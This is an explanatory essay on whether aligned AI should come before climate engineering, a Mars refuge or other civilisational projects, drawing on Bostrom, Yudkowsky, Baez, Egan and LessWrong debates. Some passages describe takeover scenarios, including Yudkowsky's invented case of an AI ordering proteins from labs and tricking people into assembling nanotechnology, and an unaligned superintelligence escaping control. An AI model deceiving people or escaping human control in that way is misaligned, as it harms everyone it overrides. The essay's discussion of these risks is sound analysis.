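# Whether to Build Aligned AI Before Other Large Civilisational Projects

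## The choice and the ideas needed to understand it

Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the early 2000s over whether to build aligned AI before other large civilisational projects. Aligned AI is artificial intelligence that reliably pursues what people would want it to pursue. The rival projects, which are just as ambitious, are cooling the Earth, settling or remaking another planet, and making people and institutions wiser. Each would probably take decades, and they all draw on the same money, talent and political attention.

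Suppose a government has set aside $300 billion for the next thirty years. It can spend the money on research to make advanced AI safe, on cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, or on a settlement on Mars. Even if its advisers agreed on how much good each project would do once complete, they would not know what to fund in the first year, because each project changes the conditions under which the others would be carried out.

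Waiting for better AI can make some projects cheaper. If AI systems can design much better rockets and life-support equipment fifteen years from now, a Mars programme that starts in sixteen years will get more for its money than one that starts today. In other cases, early work turns out to have been unnecessary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives an example from medicine. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, chemists who search for new drugs by hand make a difference only to the years before that AI arrives, because its discoveries will then far outweigh theirs.

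One project can also make another safer. A government might cool the Earth with fewer bad surprises if it already had a very capable and trustworthy AI to forecast the effects on rainfall. One project can make another impossible, since an AI that escaped human control could end both the climate programme and the Mars programme. Some opportunities disappear even if AI goes well. Forethought argues that the United States and China could agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever of them builds it first, because neither knows who will win. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign such an agreement.

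The most important project does not have to come first. A government could think Mars is the most valuable of the three projects and still fund AI first, because Mars will be cheaper later. It could also think AI is the most valuable and still begin with a treaty, because treaties take years to negotiate.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. People worry about alignment because such an AI could be very capable without having good goals. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

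An aligned system would not do that, but Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) points to two gaps in the definition of alignment. People disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, about what they value, so it is unclear what a system should be aligned with. And a country that aligns its own AI does not thereby align the AI that its enemies build. The second gap matters for the thirty-year budget because money for technical research might make one system safe without protecting the world from the next. Texts of the 2000s and early 2010s call aligned AI "friendly AI". The mathematician John Baez used that name in a 2011 forum discussion, *John Baez interviews with Eliezer parts 2 and 3*, about his conversations with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

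An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The idea goes back to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Existential risks are those that are global and leave no chance of recovery. Bostrom therefore excluded moderate global warming and even a world war with conventional weapons, which he thought humanity could endure, though he did not regard either as acceptable. He did include runaway warming in his list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. The list runs roughly from more to less probable, by his own tentative estimate in 2002, with badly programmed superintelligence fourth, asteroid impact tenth and runaway warming eleventh.

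If the government cares only about existential risk, the case for cooling the Earth rests mostly on the small chance of extreme warming, or on ways in which ordinary warming might make other disasters more likely. If it also cares about people whom heat and drought will harm in the next thirty years, the case is much broader. Some disputes about which project should come first are really about which of these goals the money should serve. The government also cannot avoid existential risk by refusing every dangerous technology forever. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent halt to technological development would itself be an existential disaster, because humanity would never reach most of its potential.

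Planetary engineering means deliberately changing the conditions of a whole planet. One kind, climate engineering, works on the Earth's climate, for example by reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide from the air. The other kind, terraforming, makes another planet habitable for Earth life. A settlement on Mars would not need terraforming, since the settlers could live in sealed habitats. Self-sufficiency would make the settlement useful against existential risk. A settlement that could survive a catastrophe that destroys the rest of civilisation is a refuge, and a refuge can be on Earth or off it.

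Marginal value is the good that the next unit of money or effort does, as distinct from the average good done by earlier units. Suppose the first $10 billion for AI safety pays for all the best research ideas and the second $10 billion pays for mediocre ones. The programme's average results may still look excellent, but the government should ask what the second $10 billion would achieve elsewhere. Extra money can do more good against a small risk than against a larger one. Bostrom thought extinction by asteroid very unlikely, yet he suggested extra funding for the surveys that track dangerous asteroids, because some lesser risks are fairly cheap to counter.

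A Mars settlement is worth very little as a refuge until it can survive without supplies from Earth, so the first $100 billion spent on it might buy no safety and the last $10 billion nearly all of it. A government that divided its budget evenly among the three projects could end up with a settlement that would not survive if shipments from Earth stopped.

### Background risk and one-off risk

Dangers can also be divided into background risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, and one-off risk, which comes from taking a particular step. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who study how to do the most good, traces the distinction to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, which uses the terms "state risk" and "step risk".

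Asteroid strikes are the standard example of background risk. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a rate of about one impact every half a million years for bodies a kilometre or more across. That is roughly a 1 in 17,000 chance over the government's thirty years, and waiting another thirty years doubles it. (The chance of extinction is smaller still, because an asteroid would probably have to be three to ten kilometres wide to kill everyone.) The danger is the same each year, but waiting exposes people to it for longer, so they have some reason to remove it early if they can.

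The launch of superintelligence is the standard example of one-off risk. The danger arises only at launch, when it may be large, and ends if the launch goes well. Delay does not by itself increase this danger. It may well reduce it if researchers use the time to learn how to align the system, or increase it if developers who are more reckless catch up. The EA Forum entry therefore finds no general presumption for or against postponing such a step.

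Most real decisions involve both sorts of risk at once. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small chance of death each day, and the chances add up. Surgery carries a much larger immediate chance of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but would face the daily risk in the meantime. Superintelligence resembles the operation because a successful launch could also lower other dangers. In Bostrom's account, these include dangers such as war, which it could help countries avoid, and new biological weapons, which it could help counter. How long to wait depends on how quickly the operation is becoming safer and how high the daily risk from the disease is.

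Bostrom acknowledges that the analogy is weak in one respect, because AI may have no single moment of launch. It might instead spread through the economy in many small advances, with new systems arriving every few months. He expects the same considerations to apply in that case, but they may apply less neatly than he hopes. If a society spends fifteen years running powerful systems that it only half controls, each extra year brings another chance of disaster, and the supposed one-off risk becomes more like a background risk. Slowing down in the middle of such a transition could then be worse than either waiting before it starts or getting through it quickly.

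A new technology can create a one-off risk when it arrives and a background risk that continues afterwards. Nuclear weapons, for example, carry a danger of accidental war for as long as the arsenals stand ready. The EA Forum entry leans towards the view that background risks come from nature and one-off risks from technology. Since human activity is responsible for most existential risk, the entry infers that most of the total comes from moving to new situations, but some of that human-caused risk is background risk.

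AI safety research mainly reduces the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Cooling the Earth reduces a danger that grows as the planet warms. A refuge on Mars would not prevent a catastrophe on Earth, but people there might survive one. While the government works on any of these projects, the background risks it has not dealt with continue to accumulate. The long-term goal of all three projects is lasting safety, a condition in which existential risk is very low and stays low. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this "existential security".

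### Differential technological development

Advice about the order of technologies goes back to the same 2002 paper. Bostrom argues that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and commercially attractive, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. People have more influence over how quickly each technology arrives, and perhaps over which arrives first. He therefore recommends differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous.

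Bostrom's main example was molecular nanotechnology, which was hypothetical when he wrote and still is. A mature version would let people build self-replicating robots the size of bacteria. Someone with bad intentions could release robots that eat or poison the biosphere. Bostrom thought such a weapon would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it. It would also be hard to police, because its makers would not need rare isotopes or large factories. Without intervention, the weapon would therefore probably come first, leaving the world undefended for a while. Bostrom wanted the defences in place before many independent powers could attack, since a secret that many people share is extremely hard to contain.

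Both sequences end with the same two technologies. The extra danger in the bad sequence comes entirely from the time between the first technology's arrival and the second's, so order can matter even when everyone expects every project to be finished eventually.

Bostrom then applied the idea to superintelligence, which he wanted early. He wrote that superintelligence has dangers of its own, but that humanity will have to face those at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could shorten the period in which the world has destructive nanotechnology and no defence against it. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

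Nielsen doubts that the definition is clear enough for this kind of work. People often shorten it to "build defensive technologies before offensive ones", but well-informed people disagree about which technologies are defensive. Climate engineering is one of his examples. Many see it as protection against warming, but Bostrom, in a 2019 paper, advised against developing forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate on their own. Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the stratosphere, has warned that it might disrupt the Indian monsoon and so threaten the food supply of a considerable part of the world's population.

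Nielsen reads Bostrom's advice as a verdict on climate engineering in general, which seems too strong. The warning concerns methods that a lone individual could use, not a programme controlled by one or more governments. Still, this narrower reading helps Nielsen's larger argument. If the same stratospheric particles can be protective or dangerous depending on who controls them, then nobody can classify the technology without saying who will control it.

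Nielsen objects that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, its early arrival would make the nanotechnology problem worse. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders how much such judgements depend on which danger is most discussed at the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology more than AI. Even so, he now thinks it at least plausible that superintelligence will be essential for developing the protective technologies. He also thinks Bostrom gives up on bans too quickly, since a ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone determined to get around it.

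Nielsen keeps the idea despite all this. Fire-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clearly qualify as protective. New technologies are harder to classify when nobody can yet see their long-run effects, so he asks for independent people to reassess them regularly. The government with $300 billion therefore cannot label its three projects "protective" or "dangerous" in the first year and keep those labels for thirty years.

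### Five answers

People who have considered the question give five main answers. Those who put AI first expect that an aligned superintelligence could carry out most of the other projects faster and more safely than humans can. Those who put urgent work on Earth first say that warming and similar harms are already happening, while the benefits of work on AI are much harder to foresee. Those who put another planet first want a refuge in place before something on Earth, possibly AI, goes irreversibly wrong. Those who put human readiness first would hold back superintelligence until people and institutions are better able to handle it. Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, for example, combine a global ban on advanced AI with a proposal for genetically engineered geniuses to guide the eventual transition. Those who would fund several projects at once argue, as does the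 EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, that some risks are close and others distant, so resources should be spread across both.

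## The case for aligned AI first

In 2011 Baez asked Yudkowsky for advice about what to work on. Baez wanted to move from pure mathematics to something more practical, and he believed a mass extinction was under way. He thought that perhaps he should look for short-term solutions if AI would come too late to help, though technological optimists might tell him that nanotechnology would one day remove carbon dioxide from the air and that scientists would revive lost species from their DNA. Baez (2011) published Yudkowsky's answer in *This Week's Finds (Week 313)*, and it is still one of the clearest statements of the case for aligned AI first.

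The case is that an aligned superintelligence could carry out most other large projects faster and better than people can. People will eventually have to solve the alignment problem, whatever else they do, and if they fail, they lose everything else they have achieved. So the next dollar, or the next year of somebody's career, should go to alignment.

### Why other projects could wait

Yudkowsky had worked out much of the supporting argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues that a friendly AI with molecular nanotechnology could presumably solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or by creative thinking. He warns readers not to picture this too modestly. He traces cancer, which philanthropists want to cure, to the same problem as diabetes and obesity: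 nobody can program biological cells. An AI that learned to program them would deal with all three and many other diseases.

The same reasoning applies to the government with $300 billion. Human engineers would need separate programmes and staff to take carbon out of the air and to build a habitat on Mars, but a machine that could design and build almost anything cheaply could use the same ability for both.

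Yudkowsky thought an AI might acquire this ability very quickly. In a scenario he said he had made up, an AI learns to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and pays somebody to mix the vials that come back, or tricks them into it. The proteins form a crude machine, which builds a better one, and the AI has full nanotechnology in about a week. AI systems have since become very good at predicting and designing proteins, yet molecular nanotechnology is still hypothetical, so some of the later steps must be much harder than the first. That doesn't rule out his scenario, because he imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human.

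Yudkowsky argued in the 2008 chapter that leaving superintelligence alone and doing the other projects ourselves would fail in the long run. He compared humanity to a person who never ages but would still eventually die in an accident. To live a million years, that person would have to cut the yearly risk to nearly nothing, which would mean never driving or even crossing a road. A species that owns hydrogen bombs is in a similar position. Yudkowsky doubted that human institutions could ever be careful enough, and concluded that humanity will probably either become smarter or die out.

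He also doubted that everyone would abstain. If people keep building AIs, he wrote, they are dealing cards from a deck, and sooner or later they will deal out a superintelligence. Building only AIs with a fixed limit on their abilities doesn't help unless those AIs can stop other people from building unlimited ones. A treaty might stop them, but Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, expected one to be difficult to enforce because AI offers large benefits and an advantage over competitors. This part of the case is weaker if a ban can work, and Yudkowsky now supports one.

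An unaligned superintelligence could end both the government's climate and Mars programmes, whereas a failed Mars programme would leave AI research intact. Something could still be alive or thinking after alignment failed. Yudkowsky told Baez that most possible goals would lead an AI to look for the pattern it valued most and repeat it forever. People get bored and make a different piece of art next time, but an AI would do so only if its designers had built in something like boredom.

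None of this yet shows that alignment has to come first, because some problems that people must eventually deal with, such as the death of the Sun, can wait. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is urgent because people may get only one attempt. The 2008 chapter describes a possible first-mover effect, in which the first AI to pass some threshold of ability determines what happens to everyone else, much as the first apes with language and technology did. If so, only one team has to succeed, but it has to do so on its first try and before less careful developers build such an AI. Careful developers therefore need a head start, because careless ones can skip the problem of getting the AI's values exactly right.

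Researchers also take a long time to train. In a 2006 draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky cited evidence that nobody does outstanding work in any field without about ten years of effort, so alignment researchers would have to begin long before anyone urgently needed them. He also thought research was more promising than politics, because raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, would be vastly easier than pushing through a global political change, which might take decades and depend on events nobody controls.

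### Scope, marginal impact and comparative advantage

Yudkowsky advised Baez to compare causes by multiplying three factors. Scope is how much is at stake. Marginal impact is the value added by one more person or dollar. Comparative advantage is how well the work suits a particular person compared with their other options.

People are bad at judging the scale of a problem. Yudkowsky cited an experiment in which researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds were at risk, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. One explanation is that people picture a single bird with oil on its wings and choose an amount based on how sad the picture makes them. Yudkowsky concluded that people shouldn't choose between causes by how good it feels to support them.

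He then turned to the extinction crisis, comparing two futures in which intelligent life flourishes. In one, 95 per cent of today's non-primate species survive this century, and in the other only 80 per cent do. Yudkowsky didn't claim that nobody would miss the lost species, but he thought this difference was small compared with the difference between intelligent life spreading across galaxies for billions of years and dying out. A tiny increase in intelligent life's chance of survival would therefore be worth more than a large increase in the chance of saving those species.

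A project's value is the change it makes in the probability of an outcome, multiplied by how much better that outcome is than the alternative. If the survival of intelligent life matters a million times as much as the extra 15 per cent of species, then a project that is certain to save those species is worth the same as one that raises the chance of survival by one in a million.

The arithmetic is sound, but people can reasonably dispute both numbers. Anyone who gives little weight to beings who might live billions of years from now will put the ratio far below a million. The change in probability is even harder to settle, because nobody can measure whether a year of alignment research raised humanity's chances by one in a million or not at all. A conservation group, by contrast, can count the species in its reserve.

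Yudkowsky accepted that an environmental disaster could bring down civilisation, but replied that another would arise a century or two later. The collapse would then affect the very long run only if the present civilisation has a better than average chance of reaching a good future. This is one of the weaker parts of his answer, because nobody knows whether survivors would rebuild so quickly and he almost entirely leaves out the deaths.

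Yudkowsky argued that the next dollar should go to friendly AI because millions of people already worked on environmental problems, while "practically no one" worked on friendly AI. He could imagine giving it to environmentalism if there were ten environmentalists and millions of people working on friendly AI. Some people defend short-term causes by arguing that they also reduce existential risk. Yudkowsky expected such indirect help to achieve much less than direct work, and he suspected that many who made this argument were really attracted by a cause's popularity.

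Yudkowsky illustrated comparative advantage with a lawyer who wants to help a soup kitchen. The lawyer will usually feed more people by working an extra hour and donating the fee than by serving soup. Yudkowsky thought most people could not do useful research on AI, but they could work on another existential risk, teach others to reason better, or earn money and donate it. He told Baez "not environmentalism" but didn't say which of these to choose.

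His advice was about where one more person should go, given where everyone else already was. It does not imply that all environmentalists should change jobs, because each one who left would make the rest more valuable.

Yudkowsky only then answered the question about dates. He said he had no idea when AI would arrive, though he would be shocked if it took another century. When he tried to infer a date from his own behaviour, he got a median of about 2030, meaning that he would spend half his effort planning for an earlier arrival and half for a later one. That was his view in 2011, and he said the date made no difference to his decision, because alignment had the largest scope, almost nobody was working on it, and his abilities seemed to suit it.

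He was probably right for a wide range of AI arrival dates, but less so for very early or very late ones. If AI were two years away, research that depends on ten years of training would come too late, and the money might do more good if spent on delaying AI. If it were two centuries away, humanity would have to survive many other dangers first, and later researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues had themselves written in 2010 that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI drew nearer. In the meantime, they recommended work whose benefits compound, including basic theory, better forecasting and methods of international cooperation.

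### How the argument changed after 1999

Yudkowsky's thinking once centred on dates. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a crash programme to create an AI smarter than humans. He believed people would probably destroy the world with nanotechnological weapons if nobody intervened. At the rate of progress then, he expected nanotechnology around 2010 and AI around 2020, so he set a target of 2010 for AI, and preferably 2005.

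Speed was therefore the main aim. He wanted volunteers to develop the core software in the open, a new industry to give companies a reason to improve it, and enough computing power to run the result. He was prepared to fight or evade AI regulation. He also wrote that humanity was in no position to be picky about what kind of superhuman intelligence it got. By his own account, much of the plan was obsolete within a year or so, because he had come to think that a small private team might be able to build the AI.

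An appendix to the plan contains an early version of the multiplication he later used with Baez. In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to superhuman intelligence. For another action, the chances are 20 per cent and 45 per cent. The better choice depends on what happens in the remaining cases, which make up 20 per cent of the total for the first action and 35 per cent for the second.

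Yudkowsky thought no in-between state could last, so those cases too would end in destruction or in superhuman intelligence. If destruction counts as 0 and superhuman intelligence as 1, the second action is better when the remaining cases have more than a one in three chance of ending well. A cautious action that lowers the immediate chance of success can still be better if it leaves people alive to try again.

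Yudkowsky also prepared for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. He thought people would then need survival stations in space that could support life indefinitely and let a small population grow into a viable society. The stations would have to be in place before any army had nanotechnology, and well out of the line of fire. He put the survival of the species ahead of the survival of individuals, including himself. The stations are refuges, like the Mars settlement, but he valued them partly because the survivors would eventually build an AI. He also suggested storing knowledge of AI somewhere likely to escape a nuclear war, so that AI might have a better chance of arriving before nanotechnology the next time.

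However, he preferred to respond to early nanotechnology by designing an AI in advance but not running it until nanotechnology had produced vastly more powerful computers. The AI could then make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through huge numbers of possibilities, and after that start to improve itself.

By 2008 Yudkowsky saw that kind of AI as a danger. His 2008 chapter still puts AI before nanotechnology, but now the AI has to be friendly. His reason resembles Bostrom's, which is that AI would help more with nanotechnology than nanotechnology would help with AI safety. Yudkowsky adds that nanotechnology would provide enormous computers, which would make it easier to build an AI but no easier to make it friendly. He counted anything that increases computing power as a net harm because it lets people with less understanding build AI.

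The chapter therefore proposes a general rule that people should confront AI before any technology that carries a risk of catastrophe and makes AI neither easier nor harder to build. The rule could apply to some forms of climate engineering, but it gives no reason to delay safe work such as insulating houses or planting trees. To justify putting alignment ahead of that work, Yudkowsky needs his 2011 claim that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere.

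### Planetary engineering as a job for AI

Some of Yudkowsky's readers assumed that AI would do the planetary engineering. In a 2012 exchange on LessWrong, a forum that began as his blog, one commenter predicted that fifty years after somebody released a self-improving AI, Venus and Mars would be moving towards the Earth's orbit, where the three planets would circle the Sun 120 degrees apart. Huge mirrors in space would heat part of a planet's surface until material shot away at escape velocity, pushing the planet the other way like a rocket. The commenter assumed that a planet is easier to terraform at the right distance from the Sun for liquid water.

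Others pointed out that this arrangement would be unstable and need constant correction. Another participant objected that nobody knows what it takes to make a planet habitable, beyond obvious needs such as air and water, and asked why a friendly AI would choose to do this out of so many possibilities. Yudkowsky had raised the same doubt about cancer in 2008, warning that a friendly AI would not necessarily set out to cure the diseases that philanthropists happen to care about.

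The exchange is good evidence of what enthusiasts expected, but it doesn't show that anyone could move a planet. Because it is unclear which project the AI would choose, the government has little reason to pay for detailed terraforming plans now if it expects a superintelligence to take over its Mars programme. The AI might use a completely different method, or people might decide with its help that they would rather live somewhere else.

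### The version that AI companies promote

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has brought a simpler version of the argument to a much larger audience. In a September 2024 essay, he predicted "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics", a phrase that reappears in the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI's CEO vision of humanity's AI-powered glorious future*. He expected these triumphs to come gradually and eventually become commonplace. The blog post *OpenAI's Sam Altman Claims AI Will Achieve Superintelligence Soon* quotes him at greater length, reasoning that nearly limitless intelligence would supply the ideas and abundant energy would make it possible to carry them out.

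Yudkowsky could agree with much of this. He and his colleagues wrote in 2010 that an AI smarter than humans could help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear dangers. He and Altman differ on what to pay for. Altman's two ingredients are intelligence and energy, so an investor who followed his reasoning would buy chips, data centres and power stations. None of these makes an AI more likely to pursue what people want, and Yudkowsky's 2008 reasoning implies that the extra computing power does harm.

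Yudkowsky told Baez that very capable researchers should either join a cautious AI project or stay out of the field. He also wanted reckless projects to look stupid, because looking dangerous would make them more attractive. Altman's position is closer to the one Yudkowsky held in 1999, when he also wanted AI as soon as possible, though Yudkowsky hoped to escape a war and Altman promises prosperity.

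Temple (2024) replied in *MIT Technology Review* that no one can promise that AI will fix the climate, and that technical breakthroughs alone cannot stop global warming. Temple also objected to the suggestion that AI's heavy electricity use hardly matters today because AI will provide plenty of clean power later.

The point about technical breakthroughs is also a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. Countries already have solar panels and nuclear reactors, but they still argue about who should pay to replace coal. Yudkowsky claimed only that a friendly AI could solve problems that can be solved by moving atoms or by creative thinking, and a dispute over costs may not be one of them. A superintelligence might make clean power so cheap that the dispute ends, but it might also create a new dispute over who sets the Earth's temperature.

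In April 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper on preparing for superintelligence, which proposed rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the working day (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). Such reforms would not make a superintelligence work as intended, though they could help people live with one that does.

### Where the argument is weakest

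All the benefits in Yudkowsky's argument come from an aligned AI, and money can only improve the chance of getting one. If alignment is far beyond present science, extra research may barely change that chance, so its expected benefit may be small even though an aligned AI would be very valuable. Yudkowsky recognises this in his 2008 chapter, where the more hopeful scenarios assume that the problem is not completely beyond human ability.

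Accepting only the first half of the argument is also dangerous. A politician who hears that AI will fix the climate might put off cutting emissions, and an investor might try to build AI faster. If the AI is unaligned, both will have made things worse. Even a politician who funds only alignment is betting that it will succeed before the damage from warming becomes irreversible.

Another assumption is that one careful team could protect everybody. This would be true if the first superintelligence quickly became powerful enough to stop any hostile rival. If AI improves gradually at several companies, one aligned system may not be enough, and governments would need to make most systems safe. Yudkowsky thought that research aimed at the harder case would still be useful in the easier one. That is plausible for the technical work, but widespread safety would also require laws and inspections,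 which he considered a slower and less promising use of effort.

Of the claims in this case, the claim that the problem is neglected has become the least accurate. Yudkowsky (2006) could find no major works to cite on global risks from AI. In the version he published two years later, he wrote that friendly AI was absent from researchers' thinking, though he mentioned a leading textbook that discussed the risks and called for more research. In 2011 he could still say that practically nobody worked on the problem. By 2026 AI companies, universities and governments all employed people to work on it.

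If the value of one more researcher falls in proportion to the number already at work, then in a field that has grown a thousandfold, the next researcher adds a thousandth as much as before. Alignment might still be the better priority because so much is at stake. But Yudkowsky did not think the stakes alone decided the question, since he considered giving the next dollar to a movement of ten environmentalists. However, each researcher may achieve more now because they can test their ideas on powerful AI systems, which nobody could do in 2011.

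In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky described a different problem, which a very large budget would create. If a foundation suddenly offered $100 million for work on friendly AI, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to seem relevant. Most would have no real interest in the problem, and they would produce a mass of false solutions. He feared that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would produce mostly noise. He did want considerably more money for the field, but as multi-year grants for young scientists who had become interested on their own.

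The government with $300 billion has 3,000 times as much money as that imaginary foundation. Alignment research can absorb far more money than it could in 2006, but probably not an unlimited amount. The marginal value of alignment work could therefore fall below that of the other projects well before the budget ran out.

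## The case for urgent work on Earth first

When Baez asked Yudkowsky for career advice, he said, "What if the world goes to hell before our technology saves us?" Yudkowsky replied that the date of AI's arrival shouldn't decide the matter, but people who want to begin with urgent work on Earth think the date is very important.

Proponents of urgent work on Earth argue that some harms will come before AI can help, and that a later AI could not undo all of them. An AI that arrives in 2045 cannot save someone who died in a heatwave in 2035. It might remove carbon dioxide from the air cheaply, but it could revive an extinct species only if people had kept enough of its DNA. The argument is strongest for damage that is early and permanent. If AI could repair the damage later, early work would prevent only the harm done before the repair.

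Baez said that even if disaster was certain, it could be larger or smaller. He thought the living world might be passing through a bottleneck that only some species would survive, so even small actions now could make a difference. He also said that with billions of people on the planet, "we don't all have to do the same thing". Yudkowsky could accept that remark, because billions of people can still divide their work badly, and his advice concerned only what one more person should work on.

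### Baez and the Azimuth Project

Baez wrote a blog post, *What To Do?* (2011), after a reader asked what he thought of Yudkowsky's claim that environmental work was already crowded. He answered only for himself because he did not feel up to the general question. He wrote that he would have been happy to leave these problems to other people, but so many people were already doing this that it seemed untenable. He chose to continue with his Azimuth Project, which he described as a collaboration for scientists and engineers interested in saving the planet (Baez, 2012).

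Yudkowsky had influenced Baez more than this choice suggests. Baez later explained that the interview helped persuade him not to do conventional environmentalism. He had spent forty years getting good at mathematics, so he wanted to do something new that used it. The most visible part of Azimuth was a theory of networks, which he hoped would help people understand complex systems such as the climate. He admitted that the project might fail and that he still didn't feel satisfied.

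This is a reasonable answer to the point about crowding, since a field with millions of workers can still have neglected areas. Baez told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2012) that the most neglected might be those that environmentalists considered impure: nuclear power, burying carbon dioxide from power stations, and climate engineering.

In the same conversation he said AI safety would be important one day, but climate change and resource shortages were more pressing. He had seen no sign that powerful AI was near. He also was not convinced that AI safety deserved more money just because it had so little and the stakes might be so large.

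Baez doubted the expected-value calculation behind that argument. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that anyone whose choices are consistent acts as if they were maximising the expected value of something. But it applies only to people who can rank all their options, and Baez pointed out that somebody changing careers cannot even list them. He thought a person could therefore reasonably prefer a high chance of doing a little good to a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount. A commenter on LessWrong replied that if Baez could not rank two options, he could hardly justify choosing one of them. That is fair, but it shows only that Baez needed some reason for his choice, which did not have to be a calculation.

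Baez's factual judgements have proved less accurate. He told GiveWell that an oil shortage was among society's biggest problems and that most experts expected a serious one by around 2030. Shale drilling has since roughly doubled American oil production. People can misjudge which dangers are urgent even when those dangers seem close and well documented. His other premise, that there was no sign of powerful AI, was sensible in 2012 but untenable by 2026. He is still not an AI enthusiast. Introducing his *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026), he wrote that current AI wastes a lot of energy and that companies hope to use it to lay people off.

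### Egan's objection and the replies

Greg Egan, a science fiction writer whose novels many of Yudkowsky's readers admired, made a harsher criticism on Baez's blog, accusing Yudkowsky and Bostrom of inventing probabilities for "immensely unlikely scenarios" and adjusting them until their own projects seemed worth more than anything else. Egan thought both sides of the argument about AI relied on intuition. He saw no reason for others to act on Yudkowsky's hunches just because nobody could prove them wrong.

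A LessWrong user asked Egan how he would give away $100,000. Egan said he would spend a week or two looking for a research project in tropical medicine that could use the money well. If he found none, he would give it to Médecins Sans Frontières. He did not believe AI threatened human existence, and he expected $100,000 to make a negligible difference to whatever benefits AI would bring.

Yudkowsky replied that the chance of badly made AI wiping out humanity was easily above 10 per cent. He said that if somebody could show it was below 1 per cent, extra money should probably go to other neglected existential risks, such as nanotechnology, instead of AI, but it still should not go to global warming.

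So Yudkowsky and Egan disagreed about whether the probability was tiny, and Egan was wrong to suppose that Yudkowsky was multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. Participants in the LessWrong discussion tried to settle the disagreement, without much success. One wanted to see a calculation that supported even 1 per cent, and a date by which the disaster was supposed to happen. Another went through the necessary steps, from building an AI that can modify itself to its escape from human control, and could not see how anyone would get a combined probability below about 12 per cent, provided that technological civilisation lasted long enough. But the probability given to each step was a personal judgement, so the calculation could not have persuaded Egan.

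The user who had posted Baez's essay on LessWrong considered friendly AI the most important cause but agreed with Egan that there is a limit to what people should do because of a logical argument alone. The user accepted research on friendly AI as long as it didn't take money from work on risks with better empirical evidence. This rule would protect spending on climate change, for which there are long records of temperatures and sea levels. However, it would also leave people unprepared for any danger from a technology nobody has built yet, because the first good evidence might be the disaster itself.

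The same user worried that accepting Yudkowsky's argument would be unbearable, because every spare hour and dollar would then have to go to AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, replied that this was a separate issue, since anyone who could save thousands of lives by donating to public health in poor countries already faced the same demand. He said that nuclear war and engineered pandemics raised the stakes by many orders of magnitude and that AI might add a few more, but that it was not different in kind. He added that most people who care about such causes still have families, read books and pursue other projects. He advised people torn between two aims to make a deal with themselves and do both well.

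Some participants suspected that Baez was rationalising, because environmental work is respectable, while work on AI risk made a person look odd in 2011. Another warned against assuming this, because people who disagree may differ only in their probability estimates.

In an earlier exchange, a LessWrong user made a better objection to Baez, which was that humanity can survive a warmer world but not a runaway AI. This objection is consistent with giving priority to irreversible harm, because human extinction is the most irreversible harm of all. Some species will disappear sooner, but to justify putting them first, Baez also needs to show that work on AI can wait or that extra money for it would achieve very little.

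### How climate engineering would work

Of the government's three projects, cooling the Earth is the best suited to harms that arrive early. The most prominent method would use aircraft to carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would turn into tiny droplets that scatter some sunlight back into space. Volcanoes have done the same on a large scale. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world was about half a degree Celsius cooler for a year or so.

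In *Planetary Power*, a collection of essays on the politics of climate engineering, Lazard (2026) writes that past eruptions and many climate models suggest the method could start lowering the average temperature within months. Cutting emissions cannot do that, because the carbon dioxide already in the air keeps the planet warm. But the cooling would be uneven and rainfall would change, and for some regions the models disagree on whether there would be more rain or less. The oceans would also keep getting more acidic, because the carbon dioxide would still be there.

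The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so the aircraft have to keep flying. Suppose the programme is offsetting 1 °C of warming when it suddenly stops. Most of that degree would return within about a decade, because the greenhouse gases would still be in the air. The world now warms by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, so the temperature would rise about four times as fast as it does today. Farmers, cities and forests would have much less time to adapt than if nobody had ever cooled the planet.

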